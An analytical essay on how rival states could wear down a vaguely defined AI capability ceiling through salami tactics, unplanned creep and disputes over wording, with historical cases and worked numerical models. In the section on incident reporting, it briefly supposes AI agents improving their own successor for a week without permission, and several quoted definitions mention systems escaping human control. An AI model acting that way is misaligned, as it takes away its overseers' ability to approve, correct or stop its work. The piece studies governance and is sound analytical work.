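# Salami tactics and gradual creep toward a vaguely defined AI capability ceiling

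## What a capability ceiling is and how small steps could wear it down

A capability ceiling is an agreed or threatened limit on how capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems may become, with everything below the limit allowed. Proposals for rival powers, chiefly the United States and China, often set the ceiling at a very advanced stage of AI development. Some would forbid superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Others would forbid automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The two countries would go on competing as before below the limit, with larger data centres, better commercial models and new military uses.

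Such a limit could rest on threats alone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. It singles out an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead proposes a treaty that would affect development only when models "get too close to being able to cause global threats". *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040.

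A limit at the far end of AI development is appealing because it restricts governments little until they get there. Their interests are also most likely to align at that point. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two purely self-interested states, each with a threshold of catastrophic risk above which a pause is its best response to the other. A government that would refuse any general slowdown might still accept a ban on the one development it expects to be ruinous.

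A ceiling set at superintelligence itself would permit all the development leading up to it. Some people who want to prevent superintelligence would set the limit lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, on the ground that nobody knows when further progress would produce it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher gives the same reason, that "we also don't know where the line is", for stopping soon and well short of it.

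### Why rivals would crowd the limit

If more capable AI brings more money and military power, the most valuable system a country may lawfully own is the one just under the ceiling. A country that stops well short of the ceiling gives its rival an advantage and gets nothing in return.

Distrust also pushes countries toward the limit, because neither side can be sure the other will keep to it, and a country already close to it can respond to a violation sooner. But that country could also violate the limit sooner itself. Arms-control specialists use the word "breakout" for a fast move from permitted activity to the forbidden capability, before others can respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines breakout time for AI as the time a country would take to develop dangerous capabilities, probably in breach of an agreement or of monitoring. A rival would find it hard to tell whether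 a country near the limit was guarding against another's breakout or preparing its own.

Gan's model gives some idea of how much closeness could matter. It follows AI from a system that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain, which takes 18 months at full speed. The first half of the gain, on Gan's index of capability, takes about 15 months, so a country that halts at the midpoint could reach the end in about 3 more. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The uneven timing depends heavily on an assumption that better models speed up research, tenfold over the whole period for the same computing power.

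The distance can also shrink while neither country advances its AI. In the same model, computing power doubles every six months even during a pause. A country six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it did so two years in. A capability ceiling that doesn't limit data centre construction therefore gives less warning each year, even if neither side breaks a rule.

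### The child at the water's edge

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, described how a prohibition can fail without anyone openly defying it. His example is a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in, which doesn't yet count as being "in". If the parents let that pass, he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He then wades at the same depth, and later goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out because he moves back and forth. Before long the parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

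Schelling calls this salami tactics, which means deliberately taking something forbidden in slices, each too small to provoke a response. At every stage the parents can either start a quarrel or let the child go an inch deeper into the water, and an inch never seems worth a quarrel. Having accepted the child's last position also makes it harder for them to object to the new one, because the two differ so little.

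Governments usually begin the same tactic with a probe. One side stops a convoy or flies over a border and, if it meets resistance, claims the act was accidental or unauthorised. If nobody objects, it repeats the act on a larger scale and treats the first occasion as a precedent. The probe carries little risk because no commitment is enforced against every small violation. Schelling observed that no country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its frontier. A violation has to pass some threshold before the commitment applies, and that threshold is usually unclear.

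Schelling wrote that salami tactics depend on there being "no sharp qualitative division" between a minor trespass and a major affront, so that the intruder can enlarge his intrusion by degrees and never present a sudden challenge. Even then they can fail. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union had used them in Cuba for a long time and misjudged how much the United States would tolerate. He added that uncertainty about a commitment can also discourage probing, if the defender has a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't need to.

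### Computing power and the part AI plays in AI research

Whether AI development has a sharp division of that kind depends on how developers make AI systems. They train a model by having computers process an enormous quantity of text and other data, slightly adjusting the numbers inside the model after each batch to improve its next outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Specialised chips in data centres do the arithmetic, so the total depends on how many chips run, how fast, and for how long. A thousand chips running for ten days do about as much as a hundred of the same chips running for a hundred days. More training compute generally yields a more capable model, but better methods can achieve the same capability with less compute.

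Training is only one use of the chips. Gan divides a developer's computing power among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them safer. Because all three use the same machines, a country can build a large stock of chips for ordinary commerce and later use it for forbidden research.

Capability can't be counted directly the way chips can, so some proposals instead limit a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, usually training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets limits on training in FLOP and would check compliance by tracking chips. A proxy makes the limit clearer, but one of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the more "decoupled"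 it is from the danger that prompted it.

Automated AI research is harder to count than chips. People who develop AI think of an idea, write code to try it, run an experiment, read the results and decide what to do next. An AI system can take over any portion of this work. It may suggest a line of code to a programmer or write a whole program on request. A more independent system may run experiments overnight and report in the morning, and a still more independent one may also choose the experiments. At the extreme, many copies of the system design and train the next model while people read summaries. If that model is better at this work than the last, it can help build a still better one. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, describes recursive self-improvement as the ability of an AI model to improve itself autonomously.

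Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish fully autonomous research from today's AI-assisted research. The two extremes are easy to tell apart, but it is hard to draw a line between them because a developer can withdraw people from the work one task at a time. Schelling's child relied on this kind of continuous gradation. Superintelligence is similarly hard to define, because a system may far exceed humans at many tasks and still lag at others. A treaty would have to settle how many tasks amount to "nearly all".

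### Three ways of reaching the same place

Movement toward an AI ceiling can come about in three ways, as with Schelling's child and the water. The child goes in on purpose, but he might also have sat still while the tide came in, or honestly believed that wet feet did not count. A parent who looked up from a book would see much the same thing in each case.

A government uses salami tactics when it deliberately works its way past a limit and aims to keep each step too small to provoke a response. Suppose two governments have forbidden automated AI research, and one of them tells its leading laboratory to remove human approval from the work in stages. The laboratory lets AI agents start small experiments without permission, and the government waits to see whether its rival objects. Six months later, the agents choose the experiments. The laboratory releases each change as an upgrade to a research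 tool.

*Creep* is unplanned movement toward a limit as a result of general progress. For example, a company might train a model to write better business software and find that it is also good at the engineering on which AI research depends. The company's researchers then begin to hand the model more of their work because it saves time, which moves the company toward the ceiling without anyone intending it. Commercial competition could have this effect in the US and China at once. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported that Anthropic, a US developer, said its Mythos model was edging closer to recursive self-improvement, and that Chinese developers were seeking to close the gap.

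An *interpretive dispute* is a disagreement, honest or not, over what a limit forbids or whether someone has crossed it. Suppose AI agents in one country do nearly all the research, and a human scientist approves their plan every Friday. The country's officials say that a person directs the work. Their rivals reply that the scientist approves whatever the agents propose. Both governments may be sincere, and they may be looking at the same facts.

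Salami tactics, unintentional creep and disputes over interpretation call for different remedies. A state facing salami tactics needs to show that it will respond to small violations, since the other side is counting on its patience. Regular measurement helps against creep, if the margin is wide enough that governments learn they are approaching the ceiling in time to stop. Threats do little about creep, because the people responsible are not testing anyone's resolve and may not know how close they are. Disputes over interpretation need clearer terms and shared tests, or a forum in which officials can settle a case before either government acts on its own reading.

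Responding to creep with sabotage would punish a country for something it did not intend and could start the conflict that the ceiling was meant to prevent, while patience toward a deliberate campaign rewards it. The defender cannot always rely on the other side's explanation, because excuses that are sometimes true make false ones plausible. Schelling's example was the East German official on the road to Berlin who might really not have received his orders, or whose vehicle might really have broken down in the Americans' lane. The three can also combine. A government may notice unplanned progress toward the limit, decide to let it continue, and defend the result with an interpretation of the text that it adopted for that purpose.

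### Kinds of line, and kinds of evidence

How far small steps can wear down a ceiling depends partly on the kind of line the rivals have drawn. A red line is a stated point whose crossing is meant to trigger a response. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Hendrycks's example of "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". A red line can be vague, whereas a bright line is so clear that both sides can tell at once whether someone has crossed it.

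Some lines hold because people find them obvious, whether or not they are written down. Such a line is a focal point, an outcome that parties settle on because each expects the other to find it obvious. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange town may both walk back to the station. Strategists treat the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons, called the firebreak, as a barrier to escalation. It is the usual comparison for AI because it separates weapons by kind rather than by how much they destroy.

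No AI capability ceiling is in force between the United States and China. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the understanding that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in November 2026 concerns human involvement in military decisions and does not cover the competition for AI supremacy.

The evidence on how a ceiling would fare is therefore indirect. Official texts and published proposals can establish how closely anyone has defined what is forbidden, but not how governments would behave once bound. Theory describes the conditions under which small steps defeat a threat, and expert arguments help in judging whether AI meets those conditions and whether a deterrent needs a precise line at all. Laboratory experiments isolate the effect of an uncertain threshold on people's choices, but the stakes are small and the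 subjects are volunteers, not governments. The history of nuclear weapons and arms control involves real stakes, but the cases are few and each had several causes. The best evidence on creep is in AI developers' records, which can show whether systems approach a threshold gradually or in jumps and what companies do when they get near one. Existing numerical limits offer a more direct test of whether a number can make a line clear and how soon technical progress makes that number outdated.

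## How governments, campaigners and researchers define the two proposed limits

The United States and China have not agreed on a definition of superintelligence or of automated AI research. The closest thing to official wording comes from three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026. Campaigners, scientists and US senators have written fuller definitions, but none of them binds either government. A workable definition has to state what counts as crossing the limit and who decides, and it should be clear enough that two honest readers would usually agree on whether a given system has crossed it.

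### One dialogue with two names

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, shortly before Xi's return visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. At the meeting, American officials proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to the US defence publication War on the Rocks (2026).

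After Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two governments described the same arrangement in almost the same words but named the technology differently. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits "related to AI". Both governments promised another exchange by November and a channel for reporting incidents.

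The American name, "super intelligence", comes from Trump, who wants all US documents to use it because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". In a US government text, it means AI of any kind, including an ordinary customer-service chatbot. People who propose a capability ceiling use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond today's. A US official could therefore read a promise to limit superintelligence as a restriction on the whole industry, while a campaigner could read it as a ban on something the industry has not yet built.

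Both senses appear in a late November report by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Trump, praising an existing industry, said the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted to "ban artificial superintelligence". She listed this ban separately from a pause in advanced AI development, so she apparently meant something narrower.

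The two governments have given different accounts of whether they agreed on the name. The White House announced that both sides would use "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied only that Beijing "respects the US side's wording", according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*, and did not confirm Trump's account of Xi's reaction. This is one of the least harmful kinds of interpretive dispute, because the dialogue can go ahead even if the two sides use different names.

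A dispute over the word "incident" would do more harm. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define it. Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If an American laboratory discovered that its AI agents had been improving their own successor for a week without permission, Chinese officials might think the channel was meant for such cases, while American officials might see an internal matter that harmed nobody.

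### Human control of military decisions

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the new AI dialogue had begun. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expected the two countries to exchange methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Shared tests would help with creep, but Bessent did not name any test result that would require a developer to stop.

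Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached a more specific understanding about military uses of AI.

His descriptions of it differ in scope. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later in the interview he spoke only of launching a "major military operation". An AI system that picks a route for a small patrol has made a military decision, so a rule covering any military decision would require human involvement. A rule covering only major ones would make it optional,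 because few people would call the patrol a major operation.

"Involved" is as open to interpretation as "major". An officer might be involved by choosing a target personally, approving one that the system has chosen, or watching a screen with the power to intervene. The two governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). VOA reported that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, so its exact wording can't be checked.

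The United States and China had made a clearer statement in 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers one decision, which governments hardly ever face, about a kind of weapon that both countries can identify. It still leaves open how far a president may rely on a machine's advice.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends. This would be a case of creep, because human control would weaken without anyone ordering it.

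### No agreed limit on development

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit AI development. War on the Rocks judged that the September measures would not restrain innovation in either country, and noted that they include no means of verification or enforcement. It classed them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps in which rivals share information to make accidental conflict less likely, rather than as arms control. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, seemed to want to keep them that way. In a post that Stan quoted, he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

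Trump's remarks after Shenzhen come closest to an exception. He said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, according to *Bessent*, Frudd's (2026) report for The Epoch Times. Trump also announced "joint guardrails". But he did not say what the regulations or guardrails would contain, ruled out regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" in the race. The US government had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips three days before the meeting.

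When TechRadar published its report on 28 November, neither government had explained how even the military understanding would work. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Superintelligence: how much better than people, and at what

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit organisation, published in October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which they describe as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The phrase "all humans" sets a high bar, because the system must outperform the best person in each field. "Significantly" and "essentially all" are less precise. Imagine a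 system that beats every mathematician and programmer by a wide margin, but is only slightly better than the best diplomats at negotiation and worse than a good teacher at holding a class's attention. Honest readers could disagree about whether these exceptions are minor enough for the system to meet the definition.

The prohibition also applies to development, but the definition describes a finished system, and a developer can't know for certain what a model will be able to do before training it. A company that tries to build superintelligence and fails has arguably broken the rule. Another may build it by accident and believe until the last test that it has complied. The signatories would keep the prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely, and strong public support. They do not appoint anyone to judge whether a system qualifies or whether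 those conditions hold. Such omissions are normal in a public appeal, which has to be short enough for people with very different politics to sign, but a government could not enforce the prohibition as written.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that introduced MAIM, similarly defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Because it doesn't specify "all humans", a system that outperforms most professionals but not the leading expert in each field could come closer to meeting this definition than the campaigners'. In a November 2026 essay quoted by VOA, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, described a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". That suggests an enormous gap, but the number adds no precision because no scale exists on which one mind is a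 thousand times smarter than another.

The US Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets a much lower threshold. It defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics: it can work autonomously for long periods toward broad objectives, it matches or exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks, and it may be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

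A system that equals people at most tasks can therefore be a superintelligence under the senators' definition but fall far short of the campaigners'. The condition about escaping control is the most open to disagreement, because judging whether a loss of control is "plausible" requires a forecast, and specialists who have studied the same system for months may differ. The bill would require developers of the largest systems to submit them to a testing programme at the US Department of Energy before release, but it would not ban superintelligence. The department would recommend to Congress what permanent oversight should follow. This would at least make an institution responsible for assessing these systems, although a Chinese government would have no reason to accept an American department's findings.

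### Automated research: how much human involvement is enough

Definitions of automated AI research avoid comparing a machine's intelligence with a person's. They depend instead on what people still do in the laboratory.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on the most serious risks of AI, and agreed on several red lines. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval ...". This red line also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a developer could not avoid it by renaming an improved model.

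The scientists' wording can be read in two ways. It may restrict only what a system does, in which case a system that always waits for permission is within the limit. Or "able to" may refer to what the system could do if nobody stopped it, in which case a system capable of improving itself alone already exceeds the limit, however carefully its developer supervises it. An inspector could check what a system does from approval records. Checking what it could do would require testing it without its usual supervision, which is risky.

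*Superintelligence Strategy* sets the limit at an intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous research. On a literal reading, a laboratory stays within the limit as long as one person has a real part in the work. Under MAIM, each government would rely on its own intelligence gathering to judge whether a rival had crossed the line, so it would have to find out what work people in the rival's laboratories actually do.

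| Wording | What would cross it | Who decides | Where honest readers could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese texts on the dialogue | Nothing; they set no limit | Nobody | What counts as an "incident" |
| Bessent's account of the military understanding | A major military action without a human involved | Nobody named | What is "major"; what "involved" requires |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Nobody named | The margin, the permitted exceptions, and when development begins |
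| *Superintelligence Strategy*, on superintelligence | AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | Each rival government | The margin, and which humans to compare |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Human-level performance in most domains, with long autonomy and possible escape from control; triggers no ban | US Department of Energy tests; Congress acts | Whether a loss of control is plausible |
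| Beijing statement | AI able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | Nobody named | Ability or conduct; how much approval |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, on research | Fully autonomous AI research | Each rival government | Whether the remaining human role is real |

AI companies have written more detailed thresholds for themselves, and model treaties rely partly on quantities such as training compute. Politicians and diplomats are most likely to use the definitions in the table, because these fit in a sentence or a short list.

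### A system that does 90% of the research

Suppose an American laboratory divides its AI research into projects. An AI system does 90% of the tasks in each one, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results. People do the remaining 10%, and a scientist must approve each project before it begins. China accuses the laboratory of automating AI research, and the laboratory denies it.

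The two sides could disagree about the percentage before they reached any definition. In a project with 100 tasks, the system might do 90 that would each take a person one hour, leaving ten that take nine hours each. It would then have done 90% of the tasks but only half of the work measured in human hours. The laboratory could truthfully report 50% and its accuser 90%.

The laboratory probably stays within the limit in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because research that needs people for a tenth of its tasks isn't fully autonomous. Yet "AI-assisted" is an odd description when the AI does most of the work. The literal test also misses changes in speed, which are much of what makes autonomous research alarming. If the tasks take equal time and are done one after another, and the AI finishes its share instantly, people still need a tenth of the original time, so research can go at most ten times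 as fast. If the AI did 99% of the tasks, research could go up to a hundred times as fast and still not be fully autonomous.

Whether the laboratory complies with the Beijing statement depends on whether the statement limits conduct or ability. If it limits conduct, the laboratory complies, because the scientist's signature is explicit approval and the remaining tenth of the work is assistance. If it limits ability, the answer depends on why people still do that tenth, which outsiders could not tell. If the system can't do those tasks, it remains within the limit because it can't improve itself alone. If it could do them equally well and the laboratory kept them for people as a precaution, it has already crossed the line.

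Neither definition of superintelligence settles the matter. A system could excel at AI research but be poor at law or medicine, in which case the *Statement on Superintelligence* would not cover it. The statement might still cover the laboratory's programme if the company has announced that it is using the system to build superintelligence. Under the Senate bill, a specialised research system would not meet the requirement to match people in most domains, but a general-purpose model doing the same job might. The evaluators would then have to decide whether a signature at the start of each project makes an escape from control implausible. Even if they found that escape remained plausible, the laboratory would not have violated a ban.

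If the laboratory grows busier and nothing else changes, one scientist might have to approve 200 projects in an eight-hour day, with less than two and a half minutes for each. Every project would still have explicit approval, and an inspector would find the records complete. The managers could also make the projects larger, perhaps only to save paperwork, until a single signature covered a year of experiments by thousands of copies of the system. The Beijing scientists did not specify how much work one approval may cover.

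## Theory: why a series of small steps can defeat a threat

Suppose a government threatens to sabotage a rival's data centre if the rival fully automates AI research. It then watches the rival's laboratory let one human approval cover a day of AI experiments, later a week, and later a month. Sabotage could start a war, while the change from a week to a month does the government almost no harm. The rival knows that nobody would risk a war over so little, so it doesn't believe the threat at that point or, for the same reason, at the next change.

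The threat might still be believable against a rival that tried to take everything at once. A government that would fight to prevent a rival's monopoly on superintelligence has good reason to act if the rival announces that it will build superintelligence this year. The rival can avoid that response by dividing the move into small steps, each of which harms the defender less than responding would. If the defender lets every step pass, the rival completes the move.

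### Accepting a loss or paying to reverse it

The term "salami tactics" goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed that he had got his opponents to abandon ever larger parts of their party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) applies the term to lasting rivalries in which one side repeatedly presents the other with a limited fait accompli, a change made without the other's consent. The other side must then either accept the change or start a fight to undo it.

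Maass models this as a game with two moves. One state decides whether to take a slice, and then its rival decides whether to accept the loss or retaliate. The rival accepts the loss when

r > v(i + x)

Here r is the cost of retaliating, v is the probability that retaliation reverses the change, i is what the rival has just lost, and x is what it expects to lose later if it doesn't retaliate. Suppose retaliation costs 20 and always works, and the rival has just lost 10. It retaliates only if it expects to lose more than 10 later. If retaliation works only half the time, it retaliates only if it expects to lose more than 30 later.

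The state taking the slice makes its own calculation, in which it weighs this gain and any later ones against the cost of the move and the punishment it may suffer. From the two decisions together, Maass derives five conditions that make salami tactics attractive:

- Retaliation would cost the defender a lot.
- Retaliation would probably not reverse the change.
- The slice costs little to take.
- The defender has little fear of further slices.
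- The state taking the slice expects it to open the way to more.

A state may also go ahead when it expects punishment, if the change will be hard to reverse and the state values it more than avoiding the punishment. In Maass's account of Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea, Vladimir Putin probably expected sanctions but wanted the peninsula more than he wanted to avoid them. A government approaching an AI ceiling might likewise accept trade restrictions to reach it.

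A state that has succeeded with small steps can still switch to a large one. Inkstick's *Beneath the State Part II* notes that Maass's article appeared just before Russia's much larger invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A country that had moved close to an AI ceiling by small steps could similarly attempt a breakout over the remaining distance.

### How the United States took Florida from Spain

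Maass's older case begins in 1810, when President James Madison sent an agent to tell the residents of Spanish West Florida that the United States would welcome them if they separated from Spain. Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the surrounding district a month later. In March 1812 another American agent, George Mathews, gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves "Patriots" and seized a border town and Amelia Island. When Britain protested, Madison disavowed Mathews but told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots give the territory back. The United States took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson entered Florida to fight the Seminoles and seized every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine. Spain agreed to cede Florida in 1819.

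All five conditions were present. Spain was in no position to fight a war, because rebellions were breaking up its empire in Latin America and the European powers would not help. It had little authority left in Florida to restore. The United States spent very little, since it relied mainly on agents, local rebels and frontier militias. American leaders calmed Spanish fears by blaming private adventurers and claiming self-defence, and they wanted much more land than they had taken so far.

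The excuses worked unusually well in Jackson's case. President James Monroe rebuked him strongly enough to convince the Spanish negotiator that Jackson had acted on his own. Jackson did have orders to deal with the Seminoles, so the claim that he had exceeded his orders wasn't absurd. Secretary of State John Quincy Adams then used Jackson's conquests to press Spain for a treaty. A government whose laboratory had gone too far could likewise rebuke the laboratory and keep the results.

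Spain hoped that a precise border would stop further encroachment, so its main demand in the negotiations was a boundary that left no room for dispute. It got one that ran all the way to the Pacific. Maass says that Monroe and Adams knew the United States would probably violate it sooner or later. Six years later, when Mexico had replaced Spain as the neighbour, Adams told the US minister there to discuss moving the border farther into Texas. A clear boundary can settle an honest disagreement about where it runs, but it doesn't stop a stronger neighbour from wanting to move it.

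Florida is an easy case for salami tactics because Spain was too weak to retaliate in most places. The United States and China, by contrast, could each hurt the other in many ways. Maass also chose both of his cases because they fit the model closely, and he left states that had the opportunity to use these tactics but didn't for later research. His cases therefore illustrate how the tactics work but can't establish how often they succeed.

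### How well an AI ceiling fits the conditions

Retaliating by attacking data centres in a country with nuclear weapons would be very dangerous. Covert sabotage would be less dangerous, especially if the victim couldn't tell who was responsible. But a laboratory that mistook sabotage for an accident wouldn't learn that it had gone too far.

Advances in AI are also harder to reverse than the capture of a fort. An attack can destroy chips, but a company can keep copies of a trained model elsewhere, and researchers who found a better method will remember it. A laboratory that had removed people from its research could bring them back, but a foreign government would have trouble confirming this.

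Many steps toward automated research would leave the laboratory better off by saving it time or money, and each may make the next one easier. In Florida, by contrast, the US government had to send people and repeatedly disown them.

The condition least likely to hold is that the defender has little fear of further steps. A government that threatens force over superintelligence believes that the last steps could be ruinous, and it would respond early if it expected its rival to take them. The rival would therefore have to persuade it that development would stop in time. Commercial explanations for each step could help, because they would often be true.

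A government might also see no gain in going beyond a certain point. If it believed it could lose control of a superintelligence, it would have a selfish reason to stop before building one, like the two states modelled in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* It could still use salami tactics to reach the last position it considered safe, and its rival might disagree about where that was.

Secrecy makes AI unlike Maass's cases. Spain knew that it had lost Baton Rouge, but a government may not know that a foreign laboratory has stopped requiring approval for its experiments. A hidden step provokes no response, but it doesn't establish a precedent either, because the other side never knowingly accepted it. If several hidden steps were discovered together, they would look like the sudden challenge that salami tactics are meant to avoid.

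### A worked example with ten equal steps

In this example with invented numbers, the whole prize is worth 100 to the defender, and the rival takes it in ten steps of 10. The defender can respond at any step, at a loss of 20. A response blocks that step and all later ones but recovers nothing the rival has already taken.

A defender that considers only the current step never responds, because it would lose 20 by responding and only 10 by letting the step pass. After ten steps it has lost 100, whereas responding to the first step would have limited its loss to 20.

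A more far-sighted defender also considers what is still to come. Let k be the number of the current step, and let q be the probability that the rival will take all the remaining steps if the defender does nothing. For simplicity, the rival otherwise stops after the current step. A response at step k saves 10 for certain, plus q times the remaining 100 − 10k, so it is worth its cost if

10 + q(100 − 10k) > 20

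The value of q has to exceed 0.11 at the first step, 0.2 at the fifth and 0.5 at the eighth. At the ninth step no value of q is high enough, because the last two steps together are worth only 20, which is what the response costs.

A slight suspicion is therefore enough to justify an early response, but at that stage a defender has little evidence of what its rival intends. By the eighth step the defender has seen a clear pattern, but it has already lost 70. A patient rival can make this worse by spacing out the early steps so that they seem unconnected.

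The calculation doesn't require the rival to be hostile, because q is only the probability that the advance will continue. In a case of creep, q could be close to 1, and the defender would then have as much to lose as it would from salami tactics. But the defender might only need to share its measurements with the rival, since a government approaching the ceiling by accident may want to stop too.

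Letting early steps pass also weakens later threats. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling imagines that the United States lets the Soviet Union take California, then attacks in full force when it tries to take Texas. The Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", he writes, because the Americans had virtually told them they could have Texas. In the worked example, a rival that had taken five steps without a response could be sincerely surprised by a response to the sixth.

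The defender may also try to justify its own inaction. After East Germany built the Berlin Wall, the United States argued that its essential rights had not been violated. Schelling thought the United States had some commitment to prevent such a thing and had failed to honour it. A government that ignores a step toward an AI ceiling would have a similar motive to say that the limit never covered that step. Its rival could cite that interpretation in the next dispute.

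### When the later steps matter more

Now suppose the defender loses twice as much from each step as from the one before, with the total loss still 100. The defender loses about 0.1 from the first step and about 50 from the last.

| Step | Equal steps: already lost | Equal steps: q must exceed | Doubling steps: cost of this step | Doubling steps: already lost | Doubling steps: q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
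| 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.50 | 12.5 | 12.4 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 80 | No value is enough | 25 | 25 | Worth responding at any q |
| 10 | 90 | No value is enough | 50 | 50 | Worth responding at any q |

The defender that considers only the current step now responds at the ninth, because it would lose 25 from that step and only 20 from responding. By then it has lost about 25, and it saves the other 75. A response also becomes easier for the far-sighted defender to justify as time passes, whereas with equal steps it became harder.

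Automated AI research probably looks more like the doubling version. If the tasks left to people limit the speed of research, as in the earlier example of a laboratory whose AI does 90% of the research, raising the AI's share from 50% to 60% increases the maximum speed from 2 times the original to 2.5 times. Raising the share from 80% to 90% increases the maximum from 5 times to 10 times. In Gan's scenario, too, the second half of the capability gain takes about 3 of the 18 months.

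These assumptions are simple, though, and a shortage of chips for experiments could slow the last steps. The commercial and military advantages of better models may also grow more evenly than the speed of research. A defender worried mainly about those advantages would be in a situation closer to the version with equal steps.

If losses double with each step, even a defender that considers only the current step will eventually have a reason to respond, but a response at the ninth step may not work. Suppose it succeeds with probability s. For a defender that counts only the current step, responding prevents an average loss of 25s and is worthwhile only if s is above 0.8. For a defender that is sure the rival will finish, responding prevents an average loss of 75s and is worthwhile if s is above about 0.27.

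The chance of success could fall below even that. The rival could have copies of its system in several places and AI agents defending its networks. The response could also come too late, for example, if the last two steps take six weeks and the defender needs two months to check its intelligence and approve an operation. To respond in time, the defender might have to act by the sixth or seventh step, when it has lost less than 7. It also wouldn't know that there were ten steps, or which one the rival had reached.

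### False alarms

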